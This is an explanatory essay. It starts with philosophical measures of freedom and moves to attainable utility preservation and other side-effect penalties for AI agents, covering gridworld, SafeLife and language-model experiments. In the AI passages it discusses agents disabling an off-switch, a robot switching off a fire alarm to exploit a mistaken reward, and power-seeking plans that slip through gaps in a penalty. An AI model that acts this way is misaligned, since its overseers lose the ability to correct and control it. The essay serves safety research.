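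This seems the right response to the ugly duckling theorem. Biologists have good reasons for using some categories and not others that don't come from anyone's preference for particular animals. But while a pattern limits which attributes can have weight, it doesn't determine how much weight "mammal" should have compared with "lives in the ocean". Nehring and Puppe cite Stefan Baumgärtner's argument that measuring diversity always presupposes some kind of value judgement.

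A simpler method derives the value of a whole menu from the values of its single options and how different each pair is. This works for hierarchies and lines, but not in general. Suppose a panel has four switches, with 0 for off and 1 for on. One menu offers the settings 0000, 0011, 1010 and 0110, and another offers 0000, 0011, 1010 and 1001. In both menus, any two settings differ in exactly two switches, so comparing pairs can't distinguish the menus. Yet the first menu lets a person turn on any of the four switches, while the other menu never lets her turn on the second switch. Nehring and Puppe use these two sets, drawn as corners of a four-dimensional cube, to show that pairwise differences can leave something out.

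### Traffic lights and places of worship

Philosophers have argued over a similar question about negative liberty, the absence of obstacles that other people put in someone's way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* introduces the idea with a driver who turns left at a fork without anyone forcing the choice. On this definition, it might seem that we could measure freedom by counting obstacles.

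Charles Taylor argues against this in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979). He compares Britain with Albania, whose communist government had banned religion. Britain had far more traffic lights, which stopped most Londoners every day, whereas only a minority of Londoners worshipped in public. If we counted only the acts each country restricted, Albania might therefore count as freer. Taylor finds this absurd, because religion matters far more to people's lives than getting through a junction without stopping. As Cote puts Taylor's view, freedom is important to us because we have purposes, and a freer person can pursue more purposes and more important ones.

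Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) defends counting. One of his refinements partly answers Taylor. In an interview, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), he says that he looks at sets of actions a person could take together, rather than simply counting individual options.

For example, suppose a woman has six free hours and can spend each one driving, worshipping, reading or gardening. That gives her 4⁶ = 4,096 possible plans. If traffic controls stop her driving for one hour, she still has 3 × 4⁵ = 3,072 plans. If the government bans worship, she has only 3⁶ = 729. The ban removes more than three times as many plans as the traffic controls, even if she drives every day and would hardly ever have worshipped, because the count includes every plan she could follow, however unlikely she is to choose it.

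But a ban on gardening would also leave her with 729 plans. Taylor would presumably say she had lost much less freedom, but any measure that counts these plans equally would show the same loss in both cases.

### How many things can a person do?

Carter starts from a formula by the philosopher Hillel Steiner:

freedom = F / (F + U),

where F is the number of actions that nobody prevents a person from taking, and U is the number that somebody does prevent. If one person can take six actions and others prevent two, she scores 6/8, or 0.75.

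Other formulas fit equally well with the assumption that more available actions mean more freedom and more prevented ones mean less. Cote points out that Matthew Kramer squares F in the numerator, because he thinks that what people can do should count for more than what others prevent. Suppose a second person can take 30 actions and others prevent 15. She scores 0.67 on Steiner's formula, below the first person's 0.75, but 20 on Kramer's, above the first person's 4.5. Cote considers the exact exponent Kramer uses arbitrary.

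Steiner's formula also conflicts with Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom. Suppose two people in different towns can each take only one road out. The first town has only one road, while in the second, soldiers have closed nine others. Steiner's formula gives the first person a score of 1 and the second a score of 1/10, but by the axiom they are equally free. Cote thinks the axiom is beyond doubt, since neither person has any choice. Carter argues that Pattanaik and Xu fail to distinguish between freedom, choice and freedom of choice. The example suggests he has a point, because neither person has a choice of road but soldiers are obstructing only the second.

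All these formulas require us to know how many actions there are. Philosophers disagree about whether a driver who puts her arm out of the window to signal a turn is doing one thing or several. On Alvin Goldman's theory, moving her arm and signalling are different acts because they have different properties. She could then be performing infinitely many actions, since there may be no end to the ways of describing them. Carter adopts Donald Davidson's theory, on which she performs a single bodily movement that we can describe in several ways, so thinking of another description doesn't make her any freer.

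Counting movements alone would leave out their effects, so Carter gives more weight to movements whose foreseeable effects take up more space and time. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping her hands and another can't, the first has more freedom, in proportion to the size of the avalanche. To avoid counting the same effect twice, he counts a region only once if the effects of different actions overlap there. For example, being able to fire a gun with the left hand adds little freedom for someone who can already fire it with the right and send the bullet along the same path.

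Space and time may be infinitely divisible, so Carter divides them into small cells to get a finite number of movements. Cell size can change the ranking, at least if we count a person's possible paths. Suppose one prisoner has an hour in a yard of 16 square metres, and another has two hours in a yard of 4 square metres. A path records which square the prisoner occupies in each hour, and each prisoner can move to any square between hours.

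| Size of each square | Paths: large yard, one hour | Paths: small yard, two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 square metres | 4 | 1 |
| 1 square metre | 16 | 4² = 16 |
| ¼ square metre | 64 | 16² = 256 |

The first prisoner is freer when the squares are large, and the second is freer when they are small. In this case the ranking stops changing once the squares are small enough, but only because having more time eventually outweighs having more space.

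If we apply Carter's overlap rule and count every region only once, however many paths pass through it, the total no longer depends on the number of paths. It is the volume of space and time that a person's actions could affect. Cote asks why Carter doesn't use this volume directly, since we can measure volume without dividing it into cells. Measured by volume, the first prisoner scores 16 square-metre-hours and the second scores 8, whatever the grid, and using feet and minutes wouldn't change the ranking.

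Ranking every pair of positions without depending on the size of the cells or on these units is an achievement, but the measure ignores what happens inside the region. All three colours of paint would cover the same part of the crate, so by this measure, being able to choose between them adds almost nothing to being able to paint it red.

The alarm scores higher than the paint because its sound fills more space, not because there is a fire. Suppose we count only the sound and the paint. An alarm that fills a building of 1,000 cubic metres with sound for one minute affects 1,000 cubic-metre-minutes. A coat of paint 0.1 millimetres thick on one square metre of crate takes up 0.0001 cubic metres, so it would have to last about 19 years to score as much. A speaker that filled the building with music for a minute would score the same as the alarm. If we added further effects, such as people leaving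 the building, we would still be measuring the space they move through, not whether they escape.

Carter expects similar options to overlap in space, so that measuring overlap also accounts for similarity. A red car and a blue car can take the same road, so the second adds little, whereas a train goes somewhere else. Cote replies that this works only when similar things happen to be in the same place. In some Italian cities he found almost nothing affordable except pizzerias and pasta restaurants. Each occupies a different building, so their effects overlap no more than those of a Thai and a Korean restaurant, which might even be next door to each other. Conversely, someone sitting at a computer can watch a film, mark essays or play chess, which have little in common but take place in almost the same region of space.

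Davidson's theory stops new descriptions from adding actions, and measuring volume removes the need for a grid. But neither shows that cubic metres are the right thing to measure. Someone who describes the computer by what appears on its screen will reach a very different view of how many options it offers than someone who describes it by where its user sits.

### Can a measure of freedom leave values out?

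In the interview, Carter separates three properties that people tend to confuse. A measure is value-free if its definition contains no ethical terms. It is value-neutral to the extent that it doesn't favour one ethical position over others. It is value-independent if we can justify its definition without any ethical reasons. He claims only that his own measure is value-free. Volume is a physical quantity, but he accepts that someone might have ethical reasons for measuring it.

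Carter uses the distinction between value-free and value-independent measures to answer the economist Robert Sugden, who concludes that nobody can measure freedom because any measure of action depends on some evaluative perspective. Carter grants that Sugden may well be right that no measure is value-independent, but denies that this matters, since a measure can be value-free even if we chose it for ethical reasons. This seems a fair answer to the claim that measurement is impossible, but it does less to show that a value-free definition would settle disputes between people with different values. For example, if a mountaineer and a chess player disagree about which of two lives offers more freedom, measuring by volume will tend to favour the mountaineer.

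Carter keeps values out of the measure mainly because freedom seems worth having even before we know what we will do with it. Cote compares this to money, which people want before deciding how to spend it. A prisoner who is suddenly released may be delighted without thinking of any particular thing she can now do. Carter argues that if we instead measured her freedom by the value of her options, we would no longer need to talk about freedom. If being able to worship is valuable, for example, we already have a reason to protect worship, and saying that doing so also increases a total called "freedom" would add nothing.

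Kramer tries to combine the two approaches. Like Carter, he starts with physical extent, but he multiplies it by a number that reflects how valuable each kind of action is. Suppose traffic rules prevent actions with a total extent of 100, and a ban on worship prevents actions with a total extent of 20. If traffic has a multiplier of 1, the ban is the greater loss of freedom whenever worship has a multiplier above 5. Kramer can therefore agree with Taylor about Albania only if he chooses a large enough multiplier for worship.

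Kramer lets the multipliers depend only on values that freedom serves in general, regardless of what in particular people are free to do. Carter says he has never understood why this restriction should help. The multiplier for worship still depends on the value of being free to worship, so he thinks Kramer is mixing the value of particular freedoms with the value of freedom as such.

Carter's argument from uncertainty gives a convincing reason to value options we don't yet have a use for, but it doesn't obviously support measuring them by volume. If the released prisoner doesn't know whether she will want to climb mountains or play chess, she has reason to weight each option by how likely she is to want it and how much she would then gain. This averages over possible goals, and it might favour chess even though a chessboard takes up very little room.

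He also has a political argument. Liberals think a government should stay neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, so it shouldn't decide which of their options are valuable. This is a reason for it not to use Taylor's ranking of purposes or a set of multipliers like Kramer's. But a government that measured freedom by volume wouldn't treat all ways of life equally either, because it would give more weight to people whose plans take up a lot of space.

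## How does attainable utility preservation choose its goals, and did the choice matter in tests?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses the idea of averaging over goals to train agents. Designers give an agent a task and a separate set of auxiliary goals, then penalize actions that change how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues don't assume that this set includes the goal the designers really want. In their first tests, they chose the auxiliary goals at random, and the method still prevented most of the damage they were testing for. Turner later proposed a variant that uses the agent's own goal instead of an auxiliary set.

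### From a list of goals to a penalty

The algorithm has five steps:

1. For each auxiliary goal, the agent learns what its attainable utility would be after each action. This number is a Q-value, written Qᵢ(s, a) for goal i, state s and action a.
2. It compares each action's Q-value with the Q-value of doing nothing, written ∅.
3. It adds up the sizes of these differences over all the goals, counting gains as well as losses.
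4. It divides the total by a scaling term.
5. It multiplies the result by a penalty weight, λ, and subtracts it from the task reward.

In symbols, with R for the task reward, the agent maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, with attainable utilities of 6 and 4 if it does nothing. Taking a shortcut through a stack of boxes would change them to 3 and 5. The absolute changes add up to 4 and the scaling term is 10, so with λ at 0.5 the penalty is 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.2. The robot takes the shortcut only if doing so increases its task reward by more than 0.2.

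Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ, the penalty's weight, as the designers' belief about how wrong the task reward might be. The agent ignores the penalty if λ is zero and does nothing useful if λ is too high. In their tests, finishing the task ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary attainable utility to zero and made the scaled penalty exactly 1. Finishing a task with a reward of 1 therefore gave a net reward of 1 − λ, and no agent finished it when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something effective.

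The scaling term only partly corrects for the choice of units. If we score both of the robot's goals in pence instead of pounds, every number grows a hundredfold and the ratio stays at 0.4. If we convert only the first goal, the ratio becomes 301/604, or about 0.5, and nearly all of it comes from that goal. Adding a constant to the rewards also changes the ratio. With a discount factor of 0.996, an extra 0.04 per step raises each attainable utility by 10, which lowers the ratio from 0.4 to 4/30 without changing the best policy for either goal. Turner and colleagues also suggest dividing by the penalty for some mild action, which avoids the problem with added constants but requires the designers to decide which action is mild.

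### Compared with what?

The baseline is the situation against which the agent compares the results of its action. One option is the starting state, but then the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Another is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This can lead a robot to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken without the robot and so counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. AUP uses stepwise inaction, which compares acting now with doing nothing now and so penalizes each effect only once.

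The example of the robot with one key and two doors shows what the baseline does. We give the robot one auxiliary goal for each of the five outcomes behind the doors, worth 1 if it gets that outcome and 0 otherwise, and ignore discounting. If the robot waits, it can't achieve any of these goals. Opening the paint room makes three achievable, for a raw penalty of 3, and opening the alarm room makes two achievable, for a penalty of 2. If we merge the paint colours into one outcome, the penalties are 1 for the paint room and 2 for the alarm room. Before the robot uses its key, it could still achieve any one of the goals, so comparing with the starting state counts the goals each choice gives up.

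| Baseline | Colours | Paint room | Alarm room | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Separate | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Doing nothing | Merged | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Starting state | Separate | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Starting state | Merged | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Merging the colours reverses which room has the larger penalty, whichever baseline is used. Changing the baseline also reverses it, whether or not the colours are merged. Scaling can't restore the order, because it divides both rooms' penalties by the same number. Here that number would be zero, since waiting achieves none of the five goals. Adding a sixth goal, of leaving both doors shut, avoids dividing by zero and raises each room's penalty by 1.

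### "Reach this state" as a goal

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar penalty earlier, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They score how easily an agent can get from one state to another. The score is 1 if the agent is already there, and lower if getting there takes longer or might fail. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one.

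If we give AUP one auxiliary goal per state, worth 1 for reaching that state, its attainable utilities are these reachability scores, provided that the agent can't collect the same reward twice in an episode. Relative reachability counts only losses, though, so it would charge the robot nothing for opening either door on our five goals. Krakovna and colleagues write both penalties in a common form:

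Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(now)).

Here x stands for each goal in turn, Vₓ is its attainable utility, wₓ is its weight, and f determines whether gains count. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, 1 divided by the number of states. Krakovna and colleagues recognise that people often care much more about reaching some states than others, and they suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

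They also explain why they don't simply penalise a loss of empowerment. If an agent replaced the sushi on a restaurant's conveyor belt with a vase, it might have as many distinguishable futures as before, in which case the penalty would not count the lost sushi. Both empowerment and relative reachability treat the names of states alike, but only relative reachability would count the loss, because it checks separately whether the agent can reach each state before and after.

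### Thirty random goals in a gridworld

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 on five small gridworlds, each with one bad behaviour to avoid. In most, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square, and a score that it couldn't see deducted 2 for the bad behaviour. For each trial they drew 30 auxiliary goals, each giving every state an independent reward between 0 and 1, and they set λ to 0.67. They also tested versions of AUP, each with one design choice changed.

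| Level | Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | AUP | Relative reachability | Versions of AUP that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Wedging a crate in a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed | None |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed | None |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch | Failed | Passed | Failed | One-step comparison; starting-state baseline; losses only |
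| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | Passed | Passed | Failed | Never-acted baseline |
| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Starting-state baseline |

The one-step version failed to protect the off-switch because an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and waiting one step first is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1. The full version compares acting and then waiting for several steps with waiting the whole time. By then the inactive agent has been switched off, so the penalty for disabling the switch is much larger.

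All the failures of AUP in the table came from the baseline, the length of the comparison or the decision to count only losses. This doesn't show that the choice of goals is unimportant, because Turner and colleagues always drew the goals in the same way. They varied only the number of goals, and found that five were enough. Turner adds in a blog post, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, that using fewer goals did the most harm in Options, which had significantly more states than the other levels.

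Relative reachability uses different goals, but in this experiment it also had a different baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that with their other design choices it would have passed every level too. Krakovna and colleagues made a fairer comparison on three levels, which involved sushi, a vase and a box. They tested "reach this state" goals and attainable utility for a set of reward functions under the same baselines. With stepwise inaction, both measures passed all three levels. With the other baselines, both passed and failed the same levels, except in one version of the vase level, where Krakovna and colleagues suspect that learning hadn't converged.

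This is decent evidence that these two kinds of goal are interchangeable in tiny worlds. But neither experiment included a set of goals that ignored the object at risk, which would have taught us more. If every auxiliary goal were about the agent's own position, the agent would get almost no penalty for wedging a crate in a corner unless the crate blocked its path.

Information about the designers' preferences also entered these tests through the penalty weight. For each penalty and level, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designers' true preferences. The agent never saw this measure, but it helped determine how cautious the agent was.

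### One learned goal in SafeLife

The gridworlds had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test environment and noted that AUP and relative reachability needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP in that environment in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

SafeLife uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells. It gets rewards for building grey patterns in marked places or removing red ones. It gets no reward for green patterns, and the experimenters measured side effects by how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from what it would have been without the agent.

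An agent could not realistically learn to pursue a goal that gave each of billions of states its own random reward. Turner and colleagues therefore used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the picture from them. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and they trained the autoencoder on what the agent saw. This autoencoder compressed each picture to a single number, which they used as the reward for the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning to pursue this goal, and the remaining 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty.

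The tests compared this version of AUP with PPO, a standard training algorithm, with no penalty. Another version of AUP replaced the autoencoder's number with a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken picture.

| Task | Side effects with the autoencoder's goal (PPO = 100) | Side effects with the random sum |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28 | Slightly fewer than PPO |
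| Remove red cells | About 75 | Same as PPO |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63 | Slightly more than with the autoencoder |
| Build patterns while yellow cells keep appearing | 39 | 52 |

The agent with the autoencoder's goal also earned 11 percent more task reward than PPO on the last task, though it earned less on the third. A naive penalty on all cells that differed from their starting state protected green cells better than AUP did in the second and third tasks, where little else changed. On the last task, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

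So the goal seems to have mattered more here than in the gridworlds, but the penalty weights also differed. The weight for the random sum is listed as 0.001, while the weight for the autoencoder's goal rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This version of AUP also has no scaling term, so the strength of the penalty depends on each goal's units. The random sum may have done worse because it was a less useful goal or because its penalty was weaker. Turner and colleagues also write at one point that the random sum did "extremely poorly" on the last task, which conflicts with their own figures and discussion.

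On the first task, they also varied how many numbers the autoencoder used (1, 4, 16 or 64) and how many goals they defined (1, 2, 4 or 8). When the autoencoder used several numbers, each goal was a random weighted sum of them. Every setting had fewer side effects than PPO. But more numbers usually meant more side effects, and four or eight goals did worse than one, which surprised the authors because more goals had helped in the gridworlds. Goals built from more numbers were harder to learn, so the penalty probably relied on poor estimates of attainable utility.

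In these runs, the original setting, with one number and one goal, caused just over half the side effects that PPO did, compared with 28 percent in the main experiment on the same task. The results evidently depended on which levels the program happened to generate.

### What does the autoencoder pick out?

Turner and colleagues point out that they did not select an informative goal by hand, but their procedure still favoured some features of the world over others. They shrank each picture and converted it to greyscale before giving it to an autoencoder trained to reconstruct it accurately. If the autoencoder can keep only one number, that number will tend to track whatever changes the brightness of the most pixels.

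Suppose we trained such an autoencoder on pictures from a camera in the robot's building. If the crate covers 2,000 pixels and the alarm's warning light covers 4, painting the crate a darker colour changes 500 times as many pixels as switching the alarm off. The single number would probably reflect the crate but not the light, so the penalty would discourage the robot from painting the crate but not from disabling the alarm. The penalty would also be the same for red and green paint of equal brightness. The choice of camera position, picture size and training target would have given the crate more weight than the alarm, without anyone deciding that it mattered more.

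The random exploration also matters, because if a robot acting at random never opens the alarm room, the training data will contain no pictures of the alarm. This was less of a problem in SafeLife, where the things worth protecting were cells on the same grid as everything else and the agent could easily disturb them by accident.

### Why might random goals have been enough?

Turner and colleagues suggest that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, going on a hike means you take longer to reach the airport, whatever you want to do there. If the goals were unrelated, designers would have to draw an enormous number of them before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects", but five were enough.

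Suppose a patient agent will settle in its favourite reachable state, and a side effect puts half of the states out of reach. A goal with independent random rewards has a one-in-two chance of losing its favourite, so there is a 1 in 32 chance that five such goals all keep theirs and the change goes undetected. If the side effect removes just 1 percent of the states, that chance is 95 percent with five goals and 74 percent with thirty. The number of goals needed to detect a side effect therefore depends on the share of states lost, not on the size of the world.

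That share is often large because each state describes the whole environment. If a crate can be in nine places and an alarm can be on or off, there are 18 states. Getting the crate permanently stuck in one place makes eight ninths of them unreachable, and breaking the alarm makes half unreachable. But breaking any other on/off switch would also make half unreachable, even if nobody cared about the switch. Each gridworld had only one thing to damage, and the experimenters had chosen it because it mattered. The tests could therefore show that random goals detect irreversible changes, but not that they detect important ones better than trivial ones.

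The penalty for losing half the states shrinks as the number of states grows. By the n/(n + 1) rule for independent uniform rewards, losing half of 18 states lowers the favourite's average value from 0.947 to 0.9, a fall of 5 percent. That was probably enough in the gridworlds, where a safe two-step detour reduces the reward by less than 1 percent. Losing half of a million states lowers the average by about one part in a million. Even if an agent could have learned such goals in SafeLife, the penalty would have been almost zero unless the designers raised λ enormously.

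In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner argues that AUP's success in SafeLife with one goal shows that it isn't really about access to states, since preserving access to so many states should have required many goals. But the SafeLife goal was much coarser than the gridworld goals, so the two experiments didn't test the same penalty at different scales. He also proves that the average penalty over uniformly random goals is at least as large as the change in POWER, and takes this as a reason to think the penalty mainly responds to changes in power.

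The robot example shows how loose this bound can be. Under the six-outcome description, opening the paint room instead of waiting raises POWER by 0.25 and has an average unscaled penalty of 0.35. For the alarm room, the figures are 0.17 and 0.33. If we merge the colours, opening the paint room doesn't change POWER, but its average penalty is still 0.33, the same as the alarm room's. A painted crate scores higher than waiting under half of the random goals and lower under the other half. These gains and losses cancel out in POWER, whereas AUP adds up their sizes.

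The SafeLife results have another possible explanation. Once the penalty took effect, the agent learned its task faster than PPO had, so Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty partly acted as a training aid. In the blog version of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner has since called it a misconception that reward functions specify goals, and now describes rewards as signals that shape what a network learns. If so, the agent may have left the green cells alone partly because of how the penalty affected its training, and not because it was protecting its options.

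In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans judged the early results promising for some kinds of side effect and traced the remaining problems to basic design decisions. Turner was optimistic about agents that physically handle nearby objects, but added in 2021 that effects far from the agent might not show up in its auxiliary goals. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly points out that AUP protects the agent's own options, and instead puts limits on harm to the recipient of the agent's actions.

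### Penalties with named harms

These experiments used small networks trained from scratch on games. Most agents today run on large language models, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of such agents in evaluation rather than in training. Recent work that does use penalties has tended to specify which effects are bad. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps AUP's stepwise baseline for a reinforcement-learning agent but penalises only effects that the agent estimates to be negative.

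In two experiments with language-model agents, designers went further and listed the harms directly. In *RLVP* (2026), the designers wrote rules such as "read before you mutate", meaning that an agent should look at something before changing it. Penalising violations brought them close to zero on simulated administration and customer-service tasks, with little loss of success. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do each other favours that might damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the rate of harm in risky cases from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but it also reduced the share of requested favours that agents did from 77.5 to 70.5 percent.

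Among these tests, the method most similar to AUP is in Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). They keep AUP's sum of absolute differences from a baseline action but replace the auxiliary Q-values with scores from any source. They tested this on text adventure games with about five actions at each step. One language model scored each action for how much it would help the player win rewards, and five copies of a weaker model scored it for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations.

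Their method also adjusts λ as the agent acts. With a target of 10 percent, each avoidable violation raised λ by 0.09 and each step without one lowered it by 0.01, so λ stays level when one step in ten has a violation. In one game, the violation rate fell from 21.5 percent without a penalty to 10.9 percent, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, the violation rate fell from 30 to 8.2 percent, and the reward fell by about a quarter.

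Overman and Bayati also compared AUP with an adjustable penalty weight, λ, to ordinary AUP, where λ is fixed, in a gridworld where wildlife numbers rose and fell with the seasons. Both agents had the same eight auxiliary goals, one for avoiding harm to each species. When both harmed wildlife at about the same rate, on 22 to 23 percent of steps, the agent with the adjustable λ earned a reward of 70 and the one with the fixed λ earned 62. Since the goals were the same, the improvement came from adjusting λ.

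Because λ is adjusted to keep the violation rate near its target, the rate is a poor test of the scorers. When violations are too common, λ rises, and if it rises far enough the agent falls back on the baseline action. The agent can therefore meet the target even with scorers that barely distinguish harmful actions from useful ones, by giving up both. In a separate coding test, the rate followed its target about as closely with one scorer as with ten, but for the same reason this is weak evidence that the choice of scorers doesn't matter. A poor choice would mainly reduce the agent's reward. Overman and Bayati didn't run the games with scorers unrelated to ethics, so we don't know how much reward would be lost.

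## What does the dependence mean for a penalty on gaining power?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for gaining or losing the ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. The penalty depends on which goals the change affects, by how much, and how heavily those goals are weighted. When the robot with one key had a goal for each of the five outcomes behind the doors, the penalty was 3 for opening the paint room and 2 for opening the alarm room. If the designers include only the three colour goals, the penalty for the paint room is still 3, but the penalty for the alarm room is 0, because controlling the alarm doesn't help the robot get any colour.

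### What a higher penalty weight can't fix

Suppose the designers want the crate painted and give the robot a reward of 1 for painting it. By mistake, their reward function also gives 0.1 for saving electricity, which the robot can do by switching off the fire alarm. The robot can open only one door, so without a penalty it paints the crate. The table shows its reward after the designers add a penalty based on the colour goals alone.

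| Penalty weight λ | Paint the crate | Switch off the alarm | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | Paints |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Paints |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | Switches off the alarm |
| 1 | −2 | 0.1 | Switches off the alarm |

Once λ is above 0.3, the robot leaves the crate alone and disables the alarm instead. The designers turned up the penalty to make the robot more cautious, but this made it replace a harmless action with a dangerous one.

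Changing λ multiplies every penalty by the same number, so the ratios between penalties stay the same and a penalty of zero stays at zero. Overman and Bayati's safety guarantee has the same limit, since it requires a positive penalty on every action except the default, and the λ required grows as that penalty shrinks. To give the alarm room a larger penalty than the paint room, the designers have to change the goals or their weights. For example, if they add two alarm goals with a weight of 15 each, the alarm room's penalty before multiplying by λ is 30 and the paint room's is still 3. With λ at 0.1, painting then earns 0.7 and switching off the alarm earns −2.9. But they would choose those weights only if they already thought the alarm mattered more than the colour.

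A thought experiment in *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) led to a discussion of the same distinction. A robot can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into the pool on the way. If people care only about the amount of water in the bucket, the robot can undo this by refilling it. Undoing it is hard if the water has a special balance of salts for an industrial process, and impossible if the water is from a dead husband's last bath.

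Krakovna replied that designers can adjust both the penalty weight λ and the weights on individual goals. λ determines how much the bucket matters compared with the robot's task, so a low λ lets the robot kick the bucket if it is on its way to put out a fire at the far end of the pool. The goal weights determine how much the bucket's contents matter in themselves. Lowering λ can't replace adjusting the goal weights, because it also reduces the penalty for everything else the robot affects on its way to the fire.

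Turner and colleagues see an advantage in basing the penalty on goals. They imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets, and using those goals as the auxiliary set for a more ambitious task. The agent would then be penalized for breaking vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment, without designers having to list each bad action. They expect the penalty to be proportional to how relevant an event is to the auxiliary goals. This also means that the penalty for affecting an alarm would be close to zero if the alarm had little bearing on vases, cleaning or widgets.

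### Missing a danger and charging for something harmless

A penalty on gaining power can miss a dangerous gain or heavily penalize a harmless one. Armstrong points out that choosing the goals at random risks both errors. The robot may protect a bucket that nobody cares about if the goals include some about salt, or kick one that matters if they don't.

Turner answered that leaving the bucket alone carries no real risk, since a reasonably far-sighted robot would just walk around it. That seems right for one bucket, but Armstrong replied that nearly every action does irreparable harm to some conceivable goal, so an agent that avoided all such harm would never do anything. A robot also sometimes has to kick a bucket, and he thinks only human preferences determine when.

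The two errors also differ in how easily designers notice them. If the penalties on harmless actions are too high, the agent stands idle and someone complains. The obvious remedy is to lower λ, which also reduces the penalty on dangerous actions. If a dangerous action has no penalty, designers see nothing wrong until the agent takes it.

Optimisation makes gaps in the penalty more harmful. An agent with a penalty looks for the plan with the most reward left after the penalty is subtracted, so it is less likely to choose a harmless plan that is penalised too much and more likely to choose a dangerous plan that is penalised too little. If the agent can think of many plans, penalising a harmless one too much does little damage, because another will usually do the job. But more plans also mean more chances to find a dangerous one that the penalty misses. Suppose the penalty misses 1 percent of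 dangerous plans, independently of one another. An agent that considers ten dangerous plans has about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one that the penalty misses. For an agent that considers a thousand, the chance is over 99.99 percent. In practice the errors would often come in groups, since leaving out the alarm goals makes the penalty too low for every plan that involves the alarm.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result about agents that maximise a fixed score for outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designers put an impractically large amount of information about their preferences into the score. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. In their example, a robot with an untrained control network falls over and lies on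 the floor. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary score for what its camera sees might rearrange the whole world to get a high-scoring picture.

This supports the worry that a penalty on power will fail to count some capabilities, but it doesn't show that such a penalty must fail. The theorem concerns scores for outcomes, while AUP's penalty depends on comparing an action with doing nothing. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. A penalty on power is one way to try this, although it limits only the capabilities it counts.

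### Why large gains in power may be easy to detect

The best defence of AUP is that really dangerous agents need general resources, which help with almost any goal. Commenting on Armstrong's post, michaelcohen applied a version of this argument to the bucket. Most goals don't depend on which particular molecules are in it, so an agent that spills the water and replaces it with an identical mixture ends up roughly where it was. If a goal does need that mixture, the agent loses roughly what it takes to make it again. The penalty is therefore higher for mixtures that are harder to remake or more useful, even without any information about human preferences. He was very unsure whether AUP would work this way in practice.

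The argument is stronger for gains in power. Suppose a large amount of computing hardware would help with 90 percent of goals. If the designers choose five goals at random, the chance that it helps with none of them is 1 in 100,000. This may partly explain why five random goals were enough in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds.

The choice of goals can't reverse some comparisons. Suppose the options available after a takeover include all those available after a modest plan, which in turn include all those available after doing nothing. The inclusion order then ranks the takeover highest, and its penalty is at least as high as the modest plan's, whatever the goals, weights and units. The takeover's penalty is strictly higher if at least one auxiliary goal benefits from the extra options. Near-absolute power almost fits this pattern, but the option sets won't be nested if the description of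 each outcome includes how the agent got there.

A penalty also doesn't have to rank every pair of plans correctly. It only has to make extreme gains unattractive while leaving some useful plan worth doing. Suppose a useful plan earns a reward of u and has a penalty of p before we multiply by λ, while a catastrophic plan earns a larger reward U and has a larger penalty P. The agent prefers the useful plan to doing nothing if λ is below u/p. It prefers the useful plan to the catastrophic one if λ is above (U − u)/(P − p). Some λ meets both conditions exactly when

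P/p > U/u.

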